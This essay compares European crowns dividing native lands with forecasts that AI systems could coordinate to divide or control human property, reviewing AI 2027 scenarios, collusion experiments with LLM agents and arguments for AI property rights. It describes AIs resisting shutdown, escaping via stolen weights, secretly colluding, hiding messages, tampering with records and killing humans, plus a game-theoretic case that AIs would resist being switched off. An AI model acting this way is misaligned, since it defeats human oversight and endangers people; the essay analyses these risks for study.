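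None of these models includes a claimant that could take something but thinks it wrong to do so. Charles V showed some of this restraint in 1542 when, partly persuaded by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, he issued the New Laws. These forbade the enslavement of Indians and stopped settlers from leaving their rights to Indian tribute and labour to their heirs. Charles also had a selfish motive, since he did not want the settlers to become powerful lords. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed his viceroy in 1546. By then Charles had withdrawn the ban on inheritance, but he kept the ban on slavery. Charles's moral concerns made some difference, though less where they threatened the settlers' income.

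The Peruvian revolt also shows the problem with treating a crown as a single player. Fearon mentions but sets aside the possibility that leaders may start wars because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Overseas, subjects often took the gains while their ruler faced the consequences. Portuguese slave raiders in the interior of Brazil had little reason to care whether their king kept his treaties with Spain, because they took the captives and he had to deal with the Spanish ambassador.

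In the models, each side's strength is also mostly fixed. Fearon allows it to change, but he assumes that both sides can foresee the change. Nobody in Mexico could have foreseen the epidemics that followed the Spaniards. In 1521 Hernán Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital without tens of thousands of Native allies, many from the city-state of Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans won privileges from the crown for their help. A century later disease had killed most of their people, and Spain no longer needed their army to hold Mexico.

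## The case that AI systems would divide human property among themselves

Over about a century, the Tlaxcalans stopped being important to Spain. Some people who study AI expect humans to stop being important to AI systems much faster, and the systems then to divide human property among themselves or take joint control of it. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, compared the systems to the European crowns in a comment on a post by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory.

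### The prophet who trusted European law

Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AI systems could probably reach agreements with each other much more easily than people can. They might even merge. If two AIs each act to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, they could replace themselves with a single AI that maximises a weighted average of their scores.

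Suppose two AIs want a region that belongs to people. A war between them is worth 30 to each. If they take the whole region and share it, each scores 70, and if they leave the owners a small part, each scores 65. A merged AI that weights them equally will take everything, because 70 is more than 65 and it doesn't count the owners' losses. But if one of the two cares about the owners and values leaving them their part at an extra 12 points, the average for that plan becomes 71 (77 plus 65, divided by two), and the merged AI will choose it. So the outcome can depend on whether any party to the merger wants people to keep what they have.

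Dai concluded that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That would undercut the economist Robin Hanson's hope that the same laws would protect humans too. Dai also saw a problem for safety research, because an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that does not. This would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

In his comment, Kokotajlo imagined a Native American prophet who tells his people that the laws Europeans use among themselves will also protect Native Americans if they register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. The prophet "would have been disastrously wrong", Kokotajlo wrote. He expected humans to make the same mistake about AIs with different designs, goals and owners, and even with human instructions to compete. The AIs might fight each other and still exclude humans from any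 deal they reached.

Kokotajlo's history is slightly oversimplified. He describes the Europeans as dividing whole continents "more or less peacefully", which roughly fits Spain and Portugal in the Americas but not Britain and France in the Ohio valley. But his forecast only requires the claimants to agree about whose property doesn't count, and the crowns mostly agreed about that even when they were at war. The prophet's advice also had some chance of working. The Haudenosaunee followed something like it and kept most of their country for about sixty years, until one of the two rivals was gone.

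About three years later, Kokotajlo thought some AIs might side with humans against another AI at first, but that humans would become a liability to their allies as the AIs grew stronger. The strength test from *The Balance of Power* shows how quickly this could happen. If two AIs have strengths of 50 and 40 and humans have 15, the total is 105. The stronger AI has less than half, so it can't win alone, and the weaker one can win with human help. If both AIs then double in strength while humans stay the same, the stronger AI has 100 out of 195, which is more than half, and the weaker one can no longer win even with human help.

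A critic in the same discussion objected to such comparisons, arguing that the horses humans displaced had not built humans or put each of them to work for a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered with an invented island, Atlantis, whose people hire European servants and craftsmen from 1500 on but forbid themselves to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the economy. He found it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

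The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks starting out as a servant is enough to keep an AI obedient. But it depends on the Europeans keeping their own loyalties for three hundred years. AI developers are trying to choose the loyalties of the systems they build, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a huge advantage if they managed it.

### Two AIs and a hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the argument more directly in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are not sure there will be several AIs of similar strength, because one might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might combine. They count copies of an AI as a single AI if the copies don't seriously compete with each other.

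They then suppose that there are several AIs after all, and that these have something like property rights. Two of them could agree that "this is mine, and that is yours" and that neither will touch the other's things without a trade. The agreement wouldn't require them to recognise that humans own most of the Earth, and if humans can't resist much, the AIs have no reason to include them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could rob humans without losing the trust of other AIs. They point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his own barn. AIs could respect each other's property without extending the rule to people, just as people don't extend it to hens.

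The crowns' conduct supports this part of the argument. Elizabeth I's patent granted Gilbert heathen lands but excluded land that Christians possessed, and no other crown concluded from this that she would not respect Christian property. A reputation for honesty depends on what the other parties count as theft. But the example of the hen shows only that such a rule can be consistent, not that AIs would adopt it. Hens have never had deeds, courts or police, whereas AIs learn from a huge amount of human writing in which humans own things, and their first work is handling human property under human law.

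Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that laws would hold for long without power behind them. They ask the reader to imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice and require the human residents to obey whatever the mice decide by running across a board of written options. They can't say when the arrangement would collapse or what would replace it, but they are fairly sure the mice would not keep the property. The argument is persuasive if the gap in ability between AI systems and humans is anything like that large. It is weaker for the period before the gap grows that wide, when humans still run the power stations and could decide not to build the more capable system.

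### How one AI could trust another

Fearon's two obstacles to agreement are hidden strength and promises that nobody can enforce. Yudkowsky and Soares describe three ways AIs might get around them, none of which would be much use to humans.

A king could only guess whether his rival meant to keep a treaty, but an AI might let another AI examine it to check whether it was honest. The inspector would need to understand the network well enough to find a hidden intention to cheat. It would also need to know that the system it examined was the one in use, and that nobody would replace it afterwards. An AI that opens its mind to a rival may also reveal how it would fight, a difficulty Fearon would recognise.

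If ordinary neural networks are too tangled for others to tell whether an AI is trustworthy, the AI might redesign itself so that they could. This would take a lot of work, but being able to make reliable promises would make possible many deals that would otherwise be too risky. The AI would have to be sure that the redesign left its goals intact. It would also have to accept that anyone who could read the new design, perhaps including its developers, would learn those goals.

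Two rival AIs could together oversee the construction of a new AI that represents their joint interests. Each would then have to trust only the new AI, which it helped design, and not its rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't take part even if an AI invited them, because they couldn't design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how the third method might work. In the scenario, the two sides design a new AI to enforce their treaty, then replace their old computer chips with chips that can run only that AI. They do this in stages, at the same pace.

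The replacement gets harder to reverse as it goes on. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and has replaced 30 of them. If one side breaks the treaty, its 30 units running the new AI turn against it, as do all 100 on the other side, leaving it with 70 units against 130. After 60 replacements it would have 40 against 160, but after five it would still have 95 against 105, so the early stages are the most dangerous. Either side could hide some old chips, but AI Futures Project expects the new AI to track them down on its own side's territory.

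No treaty between crowns worked like this. Portugal's own ships did not enforce the 1494 line against Portugal. But the method depends on designers being able to give a very capable AI exactly the goals they choose, and AI Futures Project accepts that nobody can do this yet. It argues that anyone who can make such an AI follow a company's rules could also make it follow a treaty.

### The bargains in *AI 2027*

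*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario written as a forecast and meant to be plausible. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, has built an AI called Agent-4, and the company's researchers find signs that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has one ending for each result.

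In the first ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By 2028 Agent-5 and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, have different goals but have agreed to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its country's armed forces that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gets more control over factories and the military. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty, under which a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 will replace them both. The AIs prefer a deal to a war, so Consensus-1 is a compromise between their goals, but the governments believe it will work for the good of everyone.

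Humans keep their property for a while and receive a generous income. Consensus-1 asks permission before expanding into the places where they live, and gets it easily because so much money is involved and it has effectively captured the governments. In mid-2030, when people have become too much of an obstacle, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. The AIs' agreement on who will control the future thus makes human title worthless, though they never divide up houses and farms.

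If the committee votes to slow down, again by 6–4, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds Safer-4, which actually serves the committee that oversees it. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. In July 2028 it secretly offers to betray China, admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about the country, and asks what it can get in return. The two AIs quickly agree that Safer-4 will get the rights to most of the resources in space, because it and the United States are stronger, and that DeepCent-2 will get the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more.

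Consensus-1 also enforces this bargain, which a public treaty hides. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the public treaty. In 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

This second bargain is closer to Tordesillas. The two parties divide a vast region that neither has reached, and they settle the future of a country whose leaders don't know the terms. The American government does well because one of the negotiators works for it. But nearly all of what the AIs divide is in space, where nobody lives or owns anything yet. An AI that wanted resources above all could get most of them there without taking anyone's property, although it might want the Earth's factories and materials first.

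### A third party at the table

The AI Futures Project returned to the idea in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which has more companies in the race and an Agent-4 that resists being shut down. Agent-4 escapes by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then allies with the Chinese AI, here called Deep-2. For a time they need no special way to commit to the alliance, because neither can seize power without the other.

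By December 2027, Deep-2 and Agent-4 control weapons in several countries, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Elara-3, an American AI loyal to its developers, will soon be much stronger than they are, so they offer it a deal. Elara-3 would get the Earth, and the three would split the rest of the universe, with 50% for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4, and 25% for Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies.

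This is a good result for two AIs that would probably lose a war. If they cared only about their expected share of space, any offer above 10% would have been better for them than fighting, and they get 75%. They get this much because Elara-3 cares about the people who would die in a war and the two AIs do not. An AI that represents humans well may therefore save their lives but negotiate weakly for them.

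Enforcing the deal also requires governments to shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips, while inspectors look for hidden data centres. These measures have to last until there are enough of the new chips for Consensus-1, which the AIs estimate will take almost a year to make.

In a comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that at such a scale "'ownership' becomes a funny concept". Another replied that owning something means being able to steer its use and deter others from interfering, and that in the story Consensus-1's robotic police force would make this possible. If that is right, human title on Earth would depend on the same police force, and therefore on what the AIs had written into its instructions.

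The lead author was surprised to end up with Consensus-1 again. He had tried one ending without it and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. He didn't know whether this reflected something real or just his lack of imagination. Lack of imagination may be part of the explanation, since he had taken the idea from *AI 2027* and worked with the same people. Two stories from one group are not independent evidence that AIs would make such a deal.

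### What the forecasters now think

Kokotajlo wrote in his remarks on the 2026 story that its quick succession of crises and treaties felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. He also admitted a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a struggle.

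Eli Lifland, another of the main authors, discussed the original scenario in AXRP's episode 50 (2026), a podcast interview from August. He said the group had tried to write a good ending in which humanity had enough time to make its AIs safe, but couldn't find believable politics that would allow it. The slowdown ending therefore relies on luck and on solving the problem in a few months. He recalled giving the particular goals they chose for the AIs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any bargain in the story depends on those goals, so its exact terms are even less likely.

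The group has recently shortened its forecasts for when very capable AI will arrive, slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and much more in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says all its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The shorter forecasts make the question more urgent, but they have little bearing on whether the AIs would make deals with each other.

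### Agents that stop competing

Experiments have tested a much smaller version of the idea by checking whether AI agents that are supposed to compete for customers will stop competing. In 2024 Lin and colleagues had language models run simulated firms, each of which decided how much to sell of several products. Without being told to collude, the firms tended to specialise, each dominating a product and largely leaving the others alone. This is market division, which is illegal in many countries when companies agree to it.

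In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues simulated an auction market in which some of the AI sellers could message each other. The sellers colluded more when they could do this. How readily they colluded also depended on which model was running them and on whether the researchers added oversight or pressure from a superior.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, described a more blatant case in February 2026. Four agents each ran a vending machine at the same simulated location and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had been told to do whatever it took to end the year with as much money as possible. It persuaded its three competitors to fix their prices at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water.

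These results are evidence against the idea that AIs will keep competing just because people have told them to. The agents reached agreements at the expense of a third party without reading each other's minds or building a successor. Like the villagers who had one lawful buyer for their riverbank instead of two, the customers kept what they owned but got worse terms.

Dividing customers is still very different from dividing what the customers own. A seller has no right to a customer, so a firm that leaves a product to its rival takes nobody's property. The simulated customers were also mostly formulas for how much people buy at a given price, and could not resist, call the police or switch the agents off. The agents pursued profit because they were instructed to. None of these three experiments ran a closer test, which would give two agents a chance to take something that a third party plainly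 owned, with some risk of punishment, and see whether they respected each other's claims but not the owner's.

### Can a neural network keep a promise?

The AIs in these stories trust each other because they can check or design one another's goals. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which developers train rather than write line by line, and nobody can simply look up their goals. If an AI can't find its own goals in its network, it probably can't prove them to a rival.

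Dai answered this objection by arguing that if some AIs had goals that were easy to separate from the rest of the network, and were nearly as capable as the others, they could merge and would outcompete the AIs that couldn't. This may underestimate how much capability an AI loses by being readable. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain forces an AI called Safer-1 to reason in plain English so that people can follow its thoughts. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for the unreadable Agent-4. These numbers are invented, but if the real gap is similar, a readable AI might fall behind before it found another AI to merge with.

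A bargain that nobody can enforce can leave the weaker side worse off, as an example from the discussion under Dai's post shows. Suppose one side would win a war with a probability of 90%, and the war would cost each side a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and giving the stronger side nine of the faces. But if nobody can enforce the result, the stronger side can lose the roll and attack anyway. It would then win 90% of the wars fought in the remaining 10% of cases, which raises its overall chance to 99%, so the weaker side should refuse to roll.

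AIs might be even worse than kings at making agreements that hold. An AI that breaks a promise can copy itself elsewhere to escape retaliation, while a king has a capital that his enemies can find. AIs may also differ from each other more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. The treaty chips in *AI 2027* are meant to deal with the copying problem, but only once most of the world's chips have been replaced. Even then, the AIs in the 2026 story are not completely sure that they have built their secret agreement into Consensus-1 correctly.

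The difficulty of verification should not carry too much weight, because the crowns could verify little and still reached a bargain. Castile left the coast of Brazil to Portugal, although a Castilian had landed there first, and only oaths, intermarriage and the threat of retaliation held the two crowns to their agreement. The Portuguese later settled far beyond the line. Poor verification makes a bargain more fragile and probably limits it to cases where both sides gain a lot, but it does not rule one out.

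### Could developers stop it?

Developers own the computers on which the claimants run, which gives them an advantage that the people of the Caribbean never had. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, and makes them message each other in English instead. Researchers then isolate several copies and ask them the same questions about their earlier work. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict each other, and the company gets enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

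Competition between developers could also help, because each has a reason to expose a rival's dangerous AI and may have an AI that is good at spotting one. In the 2026 story, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous.

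Rivalry also gives people a reason to disbelieve warnings. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the system. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. DeepCent-2 passes, though the tests run in data centres whose security it may already control. A lie detector wouldn't settle the matter either, because neither government would trust one built by the other side's AI.

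Secret messages between AIs may be hard to catch. DeepCent-2 makes its offer through hints in its public writing that only Safer-4 understands, and the White House learns of it because Safer-4 chooses to report it. If both AIs had been misaligned, as they are in the other ending, neither would have told the humans about the offer.

The deal's enforcement is much easier to see than its negotiation. Consensus-1 needs new chips, which factories take months to make, so governments have to approve the replacement and help carry it out. In these stories they do so because they misunderstand the treaty and fear war. A government could block this particular method by refusing to install any AI that the negotiating AIs had designed, but it would have to refuse while it still controlled the factories and accept the risk of war that made the treaty attractive.

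## The case that shared property law would protect human owners

Governments might not have to block a bargain between AI systems if the systems had their own reasons to leave human property alone. Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that they could have such reasons. In his view, people should worry less about what AIs want and more about whether AIs and humans live under the same law.

### A country to retire in

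In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson asks readers to imagine that they must leave home and choose another country. They would want a place where their skills were worth something, the things they liked were cheap and nobody robbed them. Few would look for a country whose people were weak and stupid, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. A retiree could do without a market for their skills. Hanson thinks living among robots far more capable than people would be like retiring abroad, and that it could go well if the robots applied to humans the same law they used to keep the peace among themselves.

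When some readers asked why the robots would not kill everyone, Hanson replied in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* with a passage from his own 1994 essay. He argued that short people could probably kill all the tall people tonight if they organised, but then blond people might be next. Each successful attack makes another easier to organise, so even those who gain from the first have reason to fear it. A group with friends and business partners everywhere would also hear of the plan early and could suggest a different victim. Hanson added that violence is more common between groups that live apart. By his reasoning, the people of the Caribbean were in great danger from Castile, because hardly anyone there knew them, traded with them or owed them money.

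Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, worked out the argument more carefully in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim of any attack. A would-be robber has to win over members who together hold most of the group's power, and anyone he approaches may report him. Humans could therefore be powerless and still safe, as long as enough of the powerful members kept the commitment.

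Grace also saw how this could fail. If an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, the attackers hardly need to plot, since each can expect the others to join in. They also have less reason to fear becoming the next victims if no other line is as obvious. The bulls and charters drew such a line by making an exception for Christian owners. Grace concluded that it would be terrible to give humans and AIs separate laws, as if they were foreign nations.

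### Three grades of AI

In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi proposes legal rights to earn wages, own property and make contracts for AIs whose goals persist from one job to the next. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. He argues that an AI with savings would lose something if property law collapsed, so it would have a reason to defend the law.

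Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war against them. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't rob them mainly because owners everywhere else would wonder who was next and stop investing. He points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and grain and industrial output fell by about 80%, though the Russian civil war must account for some of the fall.

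Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for episode 48 of AXRP, doubted that the Alaskan example applied to people who produce nothing, because Alaskans work and are much like other Americans. In reply, Assadi described a world where humans own land and shares but no longer do useful work, and where AIs come in three grades, from A, the weakest, through B to C, the strongest. He argued that if the Bs and Cs propose to take the humans' property, the As will notice that they would then be the weakest owners left, and will object.

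Filan replied that the As still do some of the work, so the others could exclude only those who do none. But Assadi expects the As to become useless one day too, while still owning their savings. A rule that the useless can lose everything is bad for anyone who expects to retire. If AI progress continues, the Bs and Cs will eventually have the same worry.

How worried would an AI have to be? Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the precedent adds a probability *q* that the AI will later lose everything, the robbery leaves it worse off on average when:

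(1 − q) / (1 − h) < 1, which means q > h

If humans own 10% of everything, the AIs should leave them alone as long as robbing them would raise the AIs' own risk of being robbed later by more than 10 percentage points. If humans own 90%, the risk has to rise by more than 90 points. This calculation omits losses from fighting and the investment that fear would discourage, both of which strengthen the case for leaving humans alone. It also omits the AIs' likely preference for a gain now over a loss in the distant future, which weakens it. Still, it suggests that the AIs' fear of being robbed next protects humans least in the early years, when humans own nearly everything. At that stage, humans would have to rely on the AIs being too weak to win.

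Filan also asked what would happen if AIs that never become obsolete did 60% of the work and weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose their property. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that there may always be simple jobs for which a small, cheap model is best. Neither had much evidence for this part of the argument. In any case, a strike would protect humans only while the stronger AIs still needed the strikers.

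They then discussed why people don't spare pigs to avoid setting a bad example for future AIs. Assadi thinks this is mostly because animals cannot understand an offer or keep a bargain, and because most people have never thought about what might succeed them. He prefers to compare humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man could not understand how Amazon runs its business, but Amazon does not rob him. Filan was right to press the point about pigs, though, because people who work on AI risk have certainly thought about successors and, as he observed, most of them aren't vegetarians.

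His most worrying objection was that robbery might spread. If each AI independently has a 0.5% chance of trying to seize some human property, then with 139 AIs at least one attempt is more likely than not. A successful attempt gives the others less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed this was a concern and suggested that AIs might police each other.

He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if the world follows his advice, and perhaps twice that if it doesn't. He thinks the main remaining danger is that a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of AIs, outgrows the rest of the economy so fast that nobody can threaten it. He puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that might cause this at only 5–10%, which the AI Futures Project would probably call much too low.

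### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have property, but for a different reason. Peter Salib is a law professor and Simon Goldstein a philosopher. They think that under present law humans and capable AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. An AI company gains by replacing an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% with one whose goals overlap by 80%, as Salib and Goldstein put it. The first AI has reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals once the company has switched it off. "Attack" in their model includes switching off or retraining an AI, and "ignore" means leaving the other side alone:

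| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. The same holds for humans, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose small contracts between humans and AIs, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, which a court can enforce and which benefit both sides. In their model each trade is worth 3 to each party, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off would not help much either, because humans give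 something up every time they honour it, so an AI would expect them to stop.

This total counts a gain in the distant future the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would, in general, only mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With a trade every day, the series can be worth more than 5,000 to players who discount the future by up to about 20% a year. With a trade every week, the limit is about 3%. No number of trades is enough for players who discount the future by more than the limit. The model also keeps the gain from attacking fixed at 5,000 while trade makes both sides richer, although attacking a richer victim would yield more.

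Even when trade is worth more than war, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing AIs that humans mean to trade. They accept that an AI might use its rights to grow until it no longer needed anyone, so they would attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI would not be allowed to invest in weapons, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight.

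Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs wanting human labour. They think this could happen even if humans weren't better than AIs at anything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it can use its chips for something more valuable. But if the AI is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to take the power stations and let people starve.

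Assadi drops the requirement that humans be useful, but his argument depends on there being many AIs that are unequal and wary of one another. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, which would have no reason to fear being the next to lose its property. Trade might protect people while their work is worth buying, and the AIs' distrust of one another might protect them afterwards, but nobody has shown that the first protection would last until the second began.

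Assadi also thinks that wages for AIs would encourage companies to make them safer, because a company could recover its costs only by building AIs that chose to hand over their earnings. Filan objected that a company able to do that could presumably also build AIs that chose not to rob anyone. Assadi agreed that property rights would add much less to human safety if companies could always build such AIs, but he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations.

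### Mexico, Georgia and Tasmania

Against comparisons with European conquest, Assadi argues that conquerors rarely took everything, and that when they did it was usually against their own interests.

Mexico is his best example. He says the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, which is true of some of them. Cortés hanged the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, in 1525. The next year he granted Isabel Moctezuma, a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma, the labour and tribute of the town of Tacuba. Descendants of her half-brother Pedro became counts in Spain, and the Mexican government was still paying pensions to the family in the 1930s.

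Assadi is also right that Tlaxcala, Cortés's ally, kept some of its land. In 1535 Charles V promised never to put the city under a private lord, and in 1591 Tlaxcalan families who agreed to settle the northern frontier received the privileges of minor nobles. But the historian Charles Gibson, who studied Tlaxcala's records, found that Spaniards acquired a good deal of land there despite royal promises.

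These cases don't support Assadi's own mechanism very well. No Spanish landowner seems to have defended Isabel's property out of fear for his own. As Assadi told Filan, the Spaniards kept Aztec royalty because that made the country easier to run. They rewarded the Tlaxcalans for fighting. In both cases the conquerors protected people who were useful to them, which is closer to Salib and Goldstein's argument.

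The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. He contrasts Thomas Jefferson, who wanted them to take up modern farming and sell the land they no longer needed, with Andrew Jackson, who took the land anyway. He blames the taking on Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. This overstates the difference between the two presidents. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would clear the state of Native title as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. In 1803 Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see leading Indians fall into debt, since they would then sell land to pay.

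Many Cherokees did what Jefferson asked. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and the richest owned plantations worked by slaves. Georgia declared its own laws in force over their country, barred them from testifying against white people in court and gave away their land by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled for the Cherokees' side in 1832, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, but Georgia kept taking the land. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up their country. Most of the nation protested, but the Senate approved the treaty by one vote. Soldiers then forced about 16,000 people west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

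Assadi maintains that this was bad policy even for the United States, because other nations learned not to trust it. Some evidence supports this. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, and the United States spent some $30 million and lost about 1,500 soldiers in the war. But a power that can force people to negotiate does not need their trust. Native nations signed well over a hundred more treaties with the government before Congress ended the practice in 1871, and many had little choice.

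He wrongly treats Tasmania as the one clear case in which taking everything was rational, on the grounds that there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. At the end of 1831, after several years of war in which Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, the government's agent George Augustus Robinson negotiated with a group led by Tongerlongeter, a war leader. He persuaded them to stop fighting and come to Hobart, where they met the governor, George Arthur. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the two sides made a verbal treaty, and the Aboriginal survivors thought so too. The government sent them to Flinders Island, where most of them died, largely of disease. In 1846 some of those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had not been prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement that they had kept. Arthur later regretted that the colony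 had not made a treaty at the start.

Assadi calls the Tasmanians practically extinct, though about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal in the 2021 census. He thinks people don't pay ants because ants can't understand an offer, and that AIs could at least talk to humans. The Tasmanians understood and accepted an offer but still lost their land.

### Was property at home any less safe?

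If robbing one group makes every owner nervous, Europeans should have trusted their own titles less as they took more land overseas. Interest rates are a rough test, because lenders who fear confiscation charge more. The province of Holland paid about 8% on its debt around 1600 and 4% by 1655, although the Dutch conquered the Banda Islands during those years. The British government paid 8% on the loan that founded the Bank of England in 1694 and about 3% in the 1750s, while its colonists were spreading across North America. These figures show no sign of a general fear for property, but they don't prove that dispossession did no harm, because better taxes and stronger parliaments explain much of the fall.

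The historian Claudio Saunt has traced how New York bankers helped finance the dispossession of Native Americans in the 1830s by funding companies that bought up Creek and Chickasaw land. The bankers evidently did not expect Georgia or Mississippi to seize their own houses as well.

Spain fits Assadi's prediction better. From the 1520s, Charles V several times seized silver that private merchants were bringing home from America and gave them government bonds in exchange. But he did it to pay for his wars in Europe, and the merchants did not need the Aztecs' example to see that a king short of money was dangerous.

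Fear did spread in some other cases. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to an arrested merchant could not get their money back, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. In India, Assadi notes, some princes kept their lands throughout British rule. But the governor-general Lord Dalhousie annexed several states in the 1840s and 1850s and, in 1856, the large kingdom of Awadh. The annexations alarmed other Indian rulers and helped cause the revolt of 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and to seek no more territory.

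The foreign lenders lost money when the Inquisition ruined a Portuguese merchant, and the Indian princes could see that they were in the same position as the king of Awadh. An Amsterdam investor had neither reason to worry about the Bandanese. Assadi's mechanism therefore seems to need either financial ties to the victims or a likeness to them. AIs would probably have plenty of financial ties to humans at first. It is much harder to say whether an A-grade AI would think of itself as more like a human pensioner or more like a C-grade AI.

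### One legal order or two

Assadi's best reply to the history is that his argument requires a shared system of property, and Europeans and the peoples they conquered did not start out with one. Portugal and Castile needed a line in the ocean because no record that both accepted showed which of them should have what. AIs are appearing inside a legal system in which nearly everything already has a recorded owner, so they could check a land registry to see who owns a piece of land.

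That would make existing title a strong focal point. AIs that wanted to replace it would have to agree on a new division of every farm, factory and data centre, and each might end up with less than it had. Human and AI property would also be hard to separate. If an AI owned 5% of a company and human pension funds owned the rest, the same share register and courts would protect both.

Assadi admits that shared property law would protect humans only if AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to another rule, such as property for AIs alone. He doubts that AIs would unite against humans, since most ways of dividing the world in two never lead to war. He expects rival coalitions that each include both humans and AIs. He also warns that a law treating every AI as someone's property would itself divide humans from AIs and give all AIs a common grievance.

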